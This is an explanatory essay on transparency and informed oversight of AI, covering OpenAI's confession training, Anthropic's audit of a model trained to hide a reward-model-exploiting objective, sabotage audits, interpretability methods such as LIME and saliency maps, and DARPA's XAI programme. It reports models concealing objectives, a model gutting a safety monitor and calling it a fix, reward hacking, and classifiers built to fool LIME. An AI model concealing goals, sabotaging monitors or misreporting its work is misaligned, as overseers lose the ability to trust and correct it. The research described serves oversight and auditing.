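OpenAI rewards the confession and the answer separately, so nothing in the confession can raise or lower the reward for the answer. In the novelist's case, a system that had plagiarised would do best to report it, since reporting would not reduce its reward for the answer. It would also have no reason to plagiarise just to have something to confess, because the bonus reinforces only the confession. This deals with both of the failures that Saunders described.

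The drawback is that the answer is no better than before. Plagiarism still earns 8.3 and honest work 7, so training still favours plagiarism. Christiano wanted the overseer to use the report when scoring the action. If OpenAI used confessions that way, an honest confession would again lower the model's reward. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. They could still be very useful to someone deciding whether to release a model or rely on an answer.

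The researchers tested the method on tasks they had designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4 per cent of the time. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaves. If it had broken its instructions in 22 per cent of cases, for example, 4.4 per cent would mean that it failed to confess one violation in five. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed cases came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

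A more surprising result came when the researchers used a weaker model to score both the answers and the confessions, which made both rewards easy to exploit. The weaker model gave the answers higher and higher scores, while a stronger evaluator found them less and less accurate. But the confessions improved, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is generally easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will accept.

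That explanation is plausible for word counts, where a false report has to contradict the text that the judge is reading. It's less convincing for the cat pictures, because "This picture contains no hidden message" is a short, consistent claim that the judge has no way to check. The requirement to list every instruction also only partly answers Taylor and colleagues' question about what a report should contain. It leaves the list open-ended, but a violation will appear in the confession only if the model recognises it as one. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. Encouragingly, confessions still worked when the model answered without writing out any reasoning first, so they may not depend on reasoning that people can read.

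### An audit of a hidden objective

A company that trains a chatbot usually can't have people score every answer, so it trains a second AI system, called a reward model, to imitate their judgements and act as the overseer. A chatbot that knew the reward model's errors could exploit them, much as the plagiarist exploits its reader. Anthropic built such a chatbot on purpose, and its paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how teams of researchers tried to find out what was wrong with the chatbot.

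Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was to give high scores to recipes that include chocolate, even for an omelette. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, that reward models really made these errors by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52. It also exploited the other five, although the errors were connected only by its belief that reward models made them. This was good evidence that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 separate habits.

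At first the model readily admitted its objective. The researchers had to train it to keep the objective secret, partly by teaching it that reward models penalised such admissions. After that, when asked why a sushi recipe included chocolate, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. The same model could therefore give candid or misleading explanations, depending on its training. This fits OpenAI's reasons for protecting confessions from penalties, but it also shows that an explanation is of little use if nobody knows how the model learned to give it.

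Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Each team received one example of its odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list the other behaviours it produced. Three teams succeeded. They all found the small part of the training data that described the errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Four teams are too few to show much about which methods are best, and Anthropic warns that a real model's training data may not contain such a convenient explanation of its faults.

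The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into "features", which are usually easier to interpret than individual units. A single researcher gave the model some text about an AI model with worrying behaviour, looked at which features became active, and traced them to the incriminating documents within 90 minutes. Anthropic then found the documents equally well by searching the training data for documents similar in meaning to the same text. This search required no access to the inside of the model, so finding the documents did not depend on reading knowledge that the model was concealing.

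Interpretability did better when the researchers started from the behaviour. A search for documents similar to the chocolate omelette recipe only found more recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features connected with reward-model errors were active alongside the ones for cooking. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate. This is close to what Christiano wanted an overseer to have, namely information about why the agent chose an action, which the action doesn't reveal and the agent won't supply. Anthropic said that the work did not establish whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice.

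Anthropic also studied auditing techniques separately from the teams' investigation, and one of these required neither access to the model's internals nor an honest report from it. The researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation too. It had been trained in secrecy only in its role as the assistant, and when writing as the user it sometimes wrote pointed questions about what the assistant was trying to do.

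Games like this are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, they vary in skill, and experts are hard to recruit. To make methods easier to compare, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) publicly released their own version of the model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

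Anthropic has also tested the audits it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and gave them to an auditor along with two harmless ones. An automated auditing agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly. He estimated a probability of over 97 per cent that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and under 50 per cent for each harmless model.

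The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but when the agent combined thousands of notes, the sabotage no longer stood out because even the harmless models often behaved oddly. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The overseer had the necessary information but not enough attention to examine it all, which is closer to the problem of scalable oversight than to that of informed oversight.

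One of the transcripts shows why an overseer shouldn't rely on a system's own report. Somebody asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs, which stopped the crashes but also stopped the monitor from detecting anything. The model then reported that it had fixed the service by simplifying the detector. Anyone who read the code changes could see what it had done. But models can sometimes learn to evade monitoring, and Treutlein and colleagues did not train theirs to hide the sabotage. A model that introduced a subtle flaw that a competent programmer might overlook would have been a harder test of informed oversight.

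## The transparency methods MIRI's machine-learning agenda reviewed

Taylor and colleagues reviewed transparency research under "related work" for informed oversight. The review is four short paragraphs long but cites 21 works, far more than *Concrete Problems* does on the subject. Many of the methods it covers had worked by 2016, mostly on faults that a person could recognise as soon as someone pointed them out.

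### Pictures of what a network responds to

Networks that recognise images slide small filters, which are patterns of parameters, across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears in each place. First-layer filters work directly on pixels, so people can view them as small pictures. Filters in later layers work on the output of earlier ones, and people learn very little from viewing them.

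Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, got around this by running the network backwards. They gave it an image, picked one strong activation in a feature map, set all the others in that layer to zero, and undid the layers one by one until they got back to pixels. Pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block and discards its position, so they recorded the positions during the forward pass. The result looks like a fragment of the original image, made up of what had activated the feature map.

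They did this for the nine images that most strongly activated each feature map. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and edges, some in the fourth to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The reconstructions also showed that one fifth-layer map was responding to the grass in the background of photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, which is the kind of thing a user of the tank classifier would have wanted to know.

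The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve a leading network of 2012. They saw that its first-layer filters missed patterns of medium fineness and that the network sampled the image too coarsely. They shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four. The correct label was then missing from the network's top five predictions 16.5 per cent of the time, down from 18.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the pictures help engineers, but the faults were in the network's design, not in anything it had learned.

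In another test, they moved a grey square around an image and watched the output. When the square hid a dog's face but not the ball, the network's classification changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering, but the classification depended most on the wheel. An overseer who looked only at the strongest feature map would have been wrong about why the network classified the image as it did.

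Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used derivatives instead. If S(I) is the score that a network gives image I for some class, then near a particular image I₀

S(I) ≈ w · I + b,

where w is the derivative of S at I₀. A pixel with a large entry in w is one where a small change would alter the score a lot. Plotting the sizes of these entries gives a "saliency map", which takes a single backward pass through the network.

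Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects by entering them in a 2013 competition. A map may show only the most distinctive part of an object, so they combined the maps with a program that groups pixels by colour. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. The result is respectable because they had used only the names of objects, while the winner had trained on object positions. However, a map that locates an object may not explain why the network classified it as it did.

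They also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's method is almost the same as taking a derivative. The two differ at units that output zero whenever their input is negative. The derivative passes a signal back through such a unit if the unit was active, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's method passes it back if the signal itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that their method did not always work well in networks without pooling. It proposed an alternative, now usually called guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back only if both conditions hold and tends to produce much sharper pictures.

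Sharpness turned out to be a poor guide to whether a picture explained the network. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) called it a major limitation of visualisation that the people who invented a method typically judged its pictures themselves. The same year, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published "sanity checks" for saliency maps, in which they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change substantially. Maps made from plain derivatives did change, but guided backpropagation still outlined the object after the higher layers had become random. It was mostly showing the edges in the image, so an overseer could have seen much the same convincing picture from a network that could no longer classify.

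### Explaining one decision at a time

Some methods leave the network closed and vary its inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best known, LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain why a program classified a document as it did, LIME deletes words at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For images, it greys out patches. It chooses the explanation g that minimises

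Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the black box, z runs over the altered inputs, π(z) gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues simply limited the number of words or patches, usually to ten.

A small example shows what such an explanation leaves out. Suppose the black box computes f(x, y) = xy, but the overseer doesn't know this. To explain the output at a point, the overseer tries the four neighbours reached by changing both x and y by 1, each either up or down. All four are equally far from the original point, so they get equal weight. The best slope for x is the average output at the two higher values of x, minus the average at the two lower ones, divided by 2.

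| Point explained | x lower, y lower | x lower, y higher | x higher, y lower | x higher, y higher | Slope for x | Slope for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| (−2, 3) | −6 | −12 | −2 | −4 | 3 | −2 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Near (2, 3) the explanation is 3x + 2y − 6, and raising y raises the output. Near (−2, 3) it is 3x − 2y + 6, and raising y lowers the output. Each describes the black box well near the point where it was made. If every case the overseer examines has a positive x, every explanation will show that raising y raises the output, and none will show that this reverses when x is negative. The overseer might test the first explanation at (−2, 3), where it correctly gives −6. But raising y to 4 changes the explanation's prediction to −4, while the true output is −8.

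At (0, 0) the explanation implies that neither input matters, although the output depends entirely on those two inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can estimate how well an explanation fits its samples and report that estimate to the user. This would expose the failure at (0, 0), where the linear model accounts for none of the variation. It wouldn't help at the other two points, where the explanations contradict each other but fit equally well.

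"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges that a local explanation may not hold elsewhere, and proposes showing people a varied set of explanations. Its procedure picks cases that together cover the most important features. But it ignores whether a slope is positive or negative, and counts a feature as covered once it has appeared in any explanation. For the function xy, the explanation at (2, 3) already covers both inputs, so adding the one at (−2, 3) would not improve coverage, even though the slope in y is negative there.

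The choice of samples matters too. An overseer who tried only the first, second and fourth neighbours of (2, 3) would get slopes of 4 for x and 1 for y. With the first, third and fourth, the slopes would be 2 and 3, and y would seem more important than x. LIME uses thousands of samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues thought it fairly robust to this kind of noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argued that LIME's explanations involve sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

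LIME still did well in tests. One test used simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any review, so the important words were known, and LIME found over 90 per cent of them. A harder test used a program that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22 per cent of training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

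Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many such words. It did worse on the newsgroups, scoring 88.6 per cent, but better on religious and atheist web pages, scoring 69.0 per cent to the first version's 57.3. Anyone who compared only the newsgroup scores would have chosen the wrong program. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, were good at choosing the better program from the explanations. In another experiment, online recruits considerably improved the worse program by marking words for deletion, each spending under four minutes a round.

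For their best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Answering the same questions twice may have made some students more suspicious even without the explanations, but the change is large.

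These people could all see the mistake because they already knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, but informed oversight is about a system that knows something its overseer doesn't. LIME's explanations are also limited to the features someone has chosen for them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No list of image patches can explain that label, because the colour is everywhere in the photograph. A message hidden across a whole picture would be just as hard to describe with patches.

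A system can also exploit LIME because most of the method's artificial inputs look odd, like documents with half their words missing. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues, including Singh, built classifiers that recognised these inputs. The classifiers discriminated by race on real people's records but not on the artificial inputs, so LIME's explanations could attribute their decisions to an irrelevant feature. Taylor and colleagues had written that it was unclear whether black-box methods would scale to highly capable systems. Slack's classifiers were far less capable than that, and their designers had planned the deception.

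### How much an input matters

Taylor and colleagues also cite measures of how much each input influences a decision. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, imagine a removal company that uses a program to choose its staff. Men are more likely than women to be able to lift heavy weights, and more likely to get the job. Someone who sees only the results can't tell whether the program uses gender or lifting ability, but whether the company is breaking the law may depend on which one it uses.

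Their solution is to replace one input with a random value and leave the others alone. The influence of input i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X with input i replaced),

where Q is whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as the proportion of women hired. Suppose half of the applicants are women, 20 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men can lift the weights, and the program hires exactly those who can. Randomising gender changes nothing, so its influence is 0. Replacing each woman's lifting ability with that of a randomly chosen applicant raises the proportion of women hired to 40 per cent, so lifting ability has an influence of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

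Changing one input at a time can miss the influence that inputs have together. Suppose half of a bank's customers have a high income and half, independently, have large savings, and the bank approves anyone with at least one of these. For a customer with both, randomising either one makes no difference, so each has an influence of 0 on its own. Randomising both lowers the chance of approval from 1 to 3/4. Datta and colleagues therefore also measure the influence of sets of inputs, and divide it among the individual inputs using methods from the study of voting power. Here, income and savings would get 1/8 each.

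Such a report could be very useful to a rejected applicant or a regulator. It seems less useful to someone overseeing a system that processes documents or images, where the inputs are thousands of words or pixels and few of them matter individually. The method also requires complete control over the inputs, which an overseer may have during testing but not once the system is acting in the world.

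### Rules a person can read

Taylor and colleagues contrast black-box methods with models that are transparent by construction. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) produced short lists of rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first that applies. Their list for the *Titanic* gives men a 21 per cent chance of survival. Among everyone else, it gives third-class passengers 44 per cent, first-class passengers 96 per cent, and the rest 88 per cent.

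The method begins by collecting simple conditions that apply to enough people, such as "diabetes and heart disease". It then searches for good lists by adding, removing and moving conditions. A list d gets a score proportional to

P(data | d) × P(d),

where P(d) is higher for short lists with simple conditions. The risk attached to each rule comes from counting. If a rule catches 98 patients and 48 of them had a stroke, the method estimates the risk as (48 + 1) / (98 + 2), or 49 per cent.

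Letham and colleagues applied this method to 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. From records of 4,146 drugs and conditions, the method produced lists of seven lines. The first line of one list covers patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side, whose risk of a stroke within a year is 58.9 per cent. They compared methods by the probability that a patient who had a stroke receives a higher risk score than one who didn't. The lists scored 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS₂, a points system that doctors used, and 0.774 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and are very hard to read.

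Readability therefore lowered the score only slightly. Letham and colleagues could remove this loss by averaging over many lists, which scored 0.775, but they acknowledge that the result was no longer interpretable. On a more clear-cut problem, recognising whether X has won a finished game of noughts and crosses, their method found the eight winning lines and made no mistakes, which none of the six other methods did.

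Even a short rule list can mislead a careless reader. A line near the bottom gives a 16 per cent risk for patients over 60 with an altered state of consciousness, but it applies only to patients who matched none of the earlier rules. A readable model can also be wrong. A rule list trained on the pneumonia records might well have rated asthmatics as low risk.

The larger obstacle is that Letham and colleagues started with inputs that already had names. A rule about a single pixel would be explicit but uninformative. Some people still hope to build transparency in at a higher level. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* distinguishes between making networks less opaque, building more transparent agents from parts that remain black boxes ("open agency"), and moving to a different kind of AI.

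### Agents, and the rest of the agenda

Most of the work in the review concerns programs that classify things, but informed oversight is about systems that act, which Taylor and colleagues cover in one paragraph. They cite a 2016 paper by Stephanie Rosenthal, Sai Selvaraj and Manuela Veloso, from the project in which CoBots describe their routes in English, and another paper on robots that show their state with lights. In earlier research, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal let a person training a reinforcement learner see which actions it was most likely to take next, and the learner needed less training. Taylor and colleagues report that a similar technique later had mixed results.

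The agenda's remark about transparent hypothesis spaces refers to a 2016 paper by Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues, who let a learner propose a hypothesis and ask a person for a counterexample. Suppose the tank classifier proposes that every dark picture shows an American tank and every bright one a Soviet tank, and that one photograph in 100,000 shows an American tank in sunshine. A learner that asked for labels at random would need about 100,000 labels to discover its mistake, but a person who understood the hypothesis could immediately look for such a photograph. If the hypothesis were a million parameters, the person couldn't tell which photographs would contradict it.

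Elsewhere the agenda uses a system's internal state without asking anyone to understand it. Taylor and colleagues consider how to train a system to put a sandwich in a room when it could instead fool the camera with a printed picture. They suggest putting a real sandwich there and recording the state G that the system thinks the world is in. A function φ then reduces each state s to a few important features, and the system maximises

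U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖²,

so that it does better the closer the world is to the recorded state. They would choose φ to predict future observations, because moving the camera would expose the printed picture but not the sandwich. This could fail if the system fed its own sensors a complete virtual world, and they suggest a further restriction on φ for that case. A person who could read φ might simply check whether it represented sandwiches or pictures of sandwiches, but the agenda doesn't propose this.

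### From pictures to mechanisms

Taylor and colleagues called these methods only a first step, because none of them dealt with a system able to manipulate its supervisors. Since then, much of the effort has gone into mechanistic interpretability, which examines a trained network's parameters and internal activity to try to work out, step by step, what it computes. This continues the work of Zeiler and Fergus, but researchers now also routinely change something inside the network to test whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

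In 2025, Anthropic used this approach to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced some of its answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes became active before it began the second line. Suppressing the feature for "rabbit" made it end the line with another rhyme. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. This is one of the most useful results so far for an overseer, because the internal evidence showed that the model's own report was wrong, though nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

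The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a discouraging result from using sparse autoencoders to help recognise harmful requests to a language model. A simple linear classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Because the classifier also uses the model's internal activity, the result counts against sparse autoencoders more than against looking inside networks. It does mean people may be able to detect something in a network without being able to explain how the network works.

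Methods that don't look inside the model have often done nearly as well as those that do, as in Anthropic's audit and in Jiang and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues' internal monitor kept working after the model had learned to evade a different detector. This is some progress on the problem Taylor and colleagues described, but they were asking about a system that could evade whichever detector its overseer was using.

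## Programmes of 2016 and 2017 that gave transparency its own place

On 10 August 2016, two weeks after MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda, the US military's research agency, DARPA, invited proposals for a four-year programme on explaining AI systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016) cites Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, Letham and colleagues' rule lists, and LIME, three of the methods that Taylor and colleagues had just reviewed. DARPA made these methods the starting point of its programme, whereas Taylor and colleagues had treated them as related work for informed oversight. Over the next five months, the US government and FLI also published documents that gave transparency a heading.

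### Explanations for people who aren't AI experts

DARPA thought AI had become harder to explain because it had become more successful. Early systems reasoned in logical steps about symbols that people could more or less read, so a program could print the steps as an explanation. But those systems were expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world. Machine learning worked better, but its models formed their own internal representations, which made them harder to explain.

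DARPA wanted to help the end user, the person who depends on what the system decides or recommends. One example is an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity in large amounts of video and other data, and often raises false alarms. Another is a test operator who has to work out which missions an autonomous vehicle can handle. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), this user knows the subject well but isn't an expert in AI. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures had helped engineers redesign a network, but an analyst would probably get little from them.

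The programme had two technical areas. Teams in the larger one had to build complete systems, each with an explainable model and an interface that presents the explanations. The other area was for psychologists, who would summarise what is known about explanation and turn it into a computational model that predicts how well an explanation will work. In 2019, about halfway through the programme, Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA preferred the word "explainable" to "transparent" or "interpretable" partly because of this interest in psychology. They also thought that a summary of a system's inner workings isn't a sufficient explanation.

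DARPA suggested three ways to get explainable models:

- Deep explanation changes how a network is built or trained so that its features are easier to explain, or trains a second network to describe what the first is doing.
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow, as rule lists do.
- Model induction experiments on a black box and fits a simpler model to the results, as LIME does.

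DARPA added that model induction might one day use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Lipton had warned about this kind of explanation. It might satisfy a user, but an overseer would be worse off with a convincing false explanation than with none.

DARPA also assumed an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning the most accurate and decision trees the most explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call "notional", so it isn't based on measurements. Letham and colleagues had found a much smaller loss of accuracy than one might expect from the graph, at least for predicting strokes from records whose entries already had names.

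DARPA chose 11 teams to build systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study the psychology. The work began in May 2017. Some of it was closer to the safety agendas than the programme's emphasis on end users suggests. A team led by Charles River Analytics examined how networks internally represented concepts that a user had defined, which is much the same task as finding the diamond in a learned model. The team then ran experiments with each concept present or absent, and used the results to build a causal model of how the concepts affected the network's output.

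A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished "reflexive" explanations, which take no account of who is listening, from "rational" ones, which depend on a model of what the user believes. Rational explanations can be more useful because they can fill gaps in the user's knowledge, but the same model would also help a system mislead the user.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

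DARPA treated measuring explanations as a research challenge in its own right. It wanted to know whether users found an explanation clear and useful, understood the system better, did their own task better, and trusted the system appropriately. It also hoped users would be able to identify and correct the system's mistakes, but thought correction was beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time.

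The word "appropriately" is important. For example, suppose an analyst receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The analyst decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one.

| Explanations | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15 | 85 | 75 |
| Persuasive | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
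| Informative | 76 | 6 | 82 | 90 |

Persuasive explanations produce the most trust, because the analyst accepts every recommendation. Informative explanations lead the analyst to accept slightly fewer recommendations than with no explanation at all, but they produce the best decisions. Persuasive explanations also raise the analyst's score from 75 to 80, because the system is usually right. However, the analyst then accepts all 20 of the system's mistakes, which would outweigh that small gain if one of them could start a war.

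The Naval Research Laboratory was in charge of evaluation. Gunning and Aha describe experiments with four conditions. Users work with the explainable system with full explanations, partial explanations, or none, and they also work with a leading system that can't explain itself. Comparing full explanations with none measures the effect of the explanations, and the partial condition helps to identify which features of an explanation matter. The comparison with the leading system is the hardest test, because a team may have given up some accuracy to make its model explainable, and the explanations then have to make up for the loss.

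This standard of success is much more developed than anything the four safety agendas contain for transparency, but it has a serious limitation for their purposes. To score a decision as correct, the evaluator has to know which recommendations were right. Experimenters can easily arrange this, but informed oversight is about cases in which nobody available to judge the system can tell. DARPA's tests could show that explanations help people with problems whose answers someone can check. Extending that result to a system that knows more than its evaluators would require a further argument.

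According to slides from a July 2021 briefing on the programme, available on the National Academies website, 12,700 people took part in its user studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. In the Berkeley team's work on self-driving cars, people could also give the car written rules as advice, and the car changed how it drove. According to the slides, this improved safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. Such advice is a step towards letting users correct mistakes, which DARPA had thought very difficult in 2016. But the programme set out to produce appropriate trust, so higher trust shouldn't count as a success without evidence that it was appropriate.

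One slide concerns a more adversarial problem, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that a model misbehaves whenever a certain pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input. Researchers used specially constructed inputs to estimate what the trigger looked like. A person who checks for triggers is looking for deliberately hidden behaviour, and so is more like Taylor and colleagues' overseer than DARPA's analyst.

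### First on the list in the US research plan

In October 2016 the US government published a plan for federally funded AI research. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (NITRD is the programme that coordinates federal research on computing) sets out seven strategies. The fourth is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, and it has five headings:

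1. Improving explainability and transparency
2. Building trust
3. Enhancing verification and validation
4. Securing against attacks
5. Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment

A sentence in the strategy's introduction calls for more investment in AI safety and begins its list of areas with explainability and transparency. Its footnote cites both *Concrete Problems* and the FLI priorities. Neither document has a heading for explainability and transparency, so the plan arranged the subject differently from the safety agendas it cited.

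The US National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, published in 2016, has one paragraph on transparency. It describes deep learning as opaque to users and gives the example of a doctor who needs an explanation to justify a diagnosis or treatment. Like DARPA, it assumes a trade-off between explainability and accuracy, noting that decision trees come with built-in explanations but are generally less accurate. It concludes that researchers "must" develop systems that are transparent and can explain their own results, but it doesn't suggest how to do this or how to tell whether someone has succeeded.

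Transparency also appears under the plan's third strategy, on ethics and law. The plan quotes the FLI article by Russell and colleagues on the need to decide what good behaviour means in each field. It then calls for systems whose decisions people can easily interpret and so examine for bias, a conclusion the FLI article had not drawn.

The fourth strategy lists "goal misspecification", or giving a system the wrong goals, among the challenges for AI safety. The plan puts transparency first under safety, but it doesn't connect transparency to this problem and leaves it out of the part about misaligned AI. Its long-term section proposes methods for learning people's values, confining a system during evaluation, and checking whether its behaviour is still consistent with its designers' goals, but none for reading the system's goals.

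### FLI's map of the field

The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) makes that connection. Richard Mallah, who had contributed to FLI's longer survey of 2015, wrote it as material for the Beneficial AI 2017 conference and last edited it on 2 January 2017. It maps possible research topics and cites more than 480 works. Mallah said it "borrows heavily" from all four agendas, and he thanked at least one author of each for feedback, including Soares, Tegmark, Christiano and Taylor.

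He kept FLI's headings of verification, validation, security and control, and added one for foundations. Transparency is under control, in a group of topics about oversight. Mallah called the topic "monitoring" and described its purpose as helping people, or other agents, to understand what an agent is doing, why, and which alternatives it considered. It has seven entries:

| Entry | What it would give a human operator | Agenda cited |
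|---|---|---|
| Transparency of white boxes | Models that people can inspect, and ways to visualise networks | MIRI's machine-learning agenda |
| Interpretability of black boxes | Explanations from inputs and outputs | MIRI's machine-learning agenda |
| Adversarial transparency | Protection against people who exploit explanations | None |
| Visualisation and situational awareness | The context as the system sees it | None |
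| Detailed audit trails | A record to examine afterwards | None |
| Report sufficiency | Enough information, but not too much | MIRI's machine-learning agenda |
| Causal accounting | Explanations that separate causes from correlations | None |

Mallah cited the other three agendas on related topics: *Concrete Problems* on scalable oversight and trip wires, the FLI priorities on handing control between people and machines, and MIRI's first agenda on utility indifference. Only the agenda by Taylor and colleagues had much he could use on transparency. The entries that cite none of the four agendas draw on other research.

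Mallah also separated transparency from informed oversight. He listed informed oversight as one of ten approaches to scalable oversight, and placed monitoring alongside scalable oversight. He still thought transparency and informed oversight were closely linked, and suggested that more transparent reinforcement learners "may help a lot" with informed oversight. But monitoring now included separate questions, such as how to keep a useful record of what a system did.

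The white-box entry covers models that are readable by design, such as rule lists. It also includes visualising neural networks, which Mallah called a large need. Calling a neural network a "white box" stretches the term. The black-box entry covers methods such as LIME and measures of each input's influence. It also repeats Christiano's suggestion that a system could produce a report with every action.

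Adversarial transparency concerns a danger that the four agendas don't discuss. Suppose a bank explains its lending decisions, and applicants learn that the program favours people with several savings accounts. They can open more accounts without becoming any more likely to repay a loan, so publishing an explanation that was true when the bank gave it can make the program less accurate. Mallah noted that transparency can also bring large benefits when one agent creates or has to trust another, as with the programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code.

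His audit trail is a protected log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that investigators can study after something goes wrong. It is difficult to choose what to keep and how to organise it, because an agent may take in and infer an enormous amount. A record of a network's internal activity would also be as hard to interpret as the network itself. An audit trail of an agent's reasons would therefore be useful only with progress in interpretability, which a trail of its actions wouldn't need.

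Under report sufficiency, Mallah took up Taylor and colleagues' question about what a report should contain. They had worried that a system could leave something out, while he worried more about overwhelming the operator. He suggested explaining the main factors in a decision and what would have changed it, and letting the operator ask for more. Ideally, the agent would judge for itself when a situation was risky or uncertain and report in more detail. That is reasonable for an honest system with a busy operator, but a system with something to hide could class the situation as routine and send a short report.

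Mallah's conference took place at Asilomar in California that January and produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, two of which concern transparency. One is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The other is that an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit.

### Different reasons for wanting to understand

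The Asilomar principles and the US plan's passage on bias are about accountability: when someone has been harmed or treated unfairly, other people need to find out why. DARPA wanted soldiers and analysts to make good use of systems the military expected to have anyway. The four safety agendas aimed to prevent accidents and misaligned goals, so an explanation would be useful for that purpose mainly if it revealed that a system was about to do something its designers didn't want.

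These purposes require somewhat different research. A doctor who wants to justify a diagnosis needs an explanation of one decision, in medical terms. Someone who suspects that a system has the wrong goal needs to know what it would do in situations that haven't arisen yet, and can't assume that its explanations are honest. DARPA's call doesn't discuss systems that try to deceive their users.

The purposes also overlap a good deal. DARPA's test operator has to decide whether a vehicle will cope with missions its designers never anticipated, which is the problem *Concrete Problems* calls distributional shift. A hospital that looked for an explanation of its pneumonia model's ratings might have discovered the danger to asthmatics. Much of the research DARPA paid for would therefore have been useful to the safety agendas, even though its stated purpose was to build trust.

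### Official plans since then

The US government kept its 2016 arrangement for several years. Its 2019 update again put explainability and transparency under the safety strategy. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) carries over text from both earlier plans and adds one strategy, on international collaboration.

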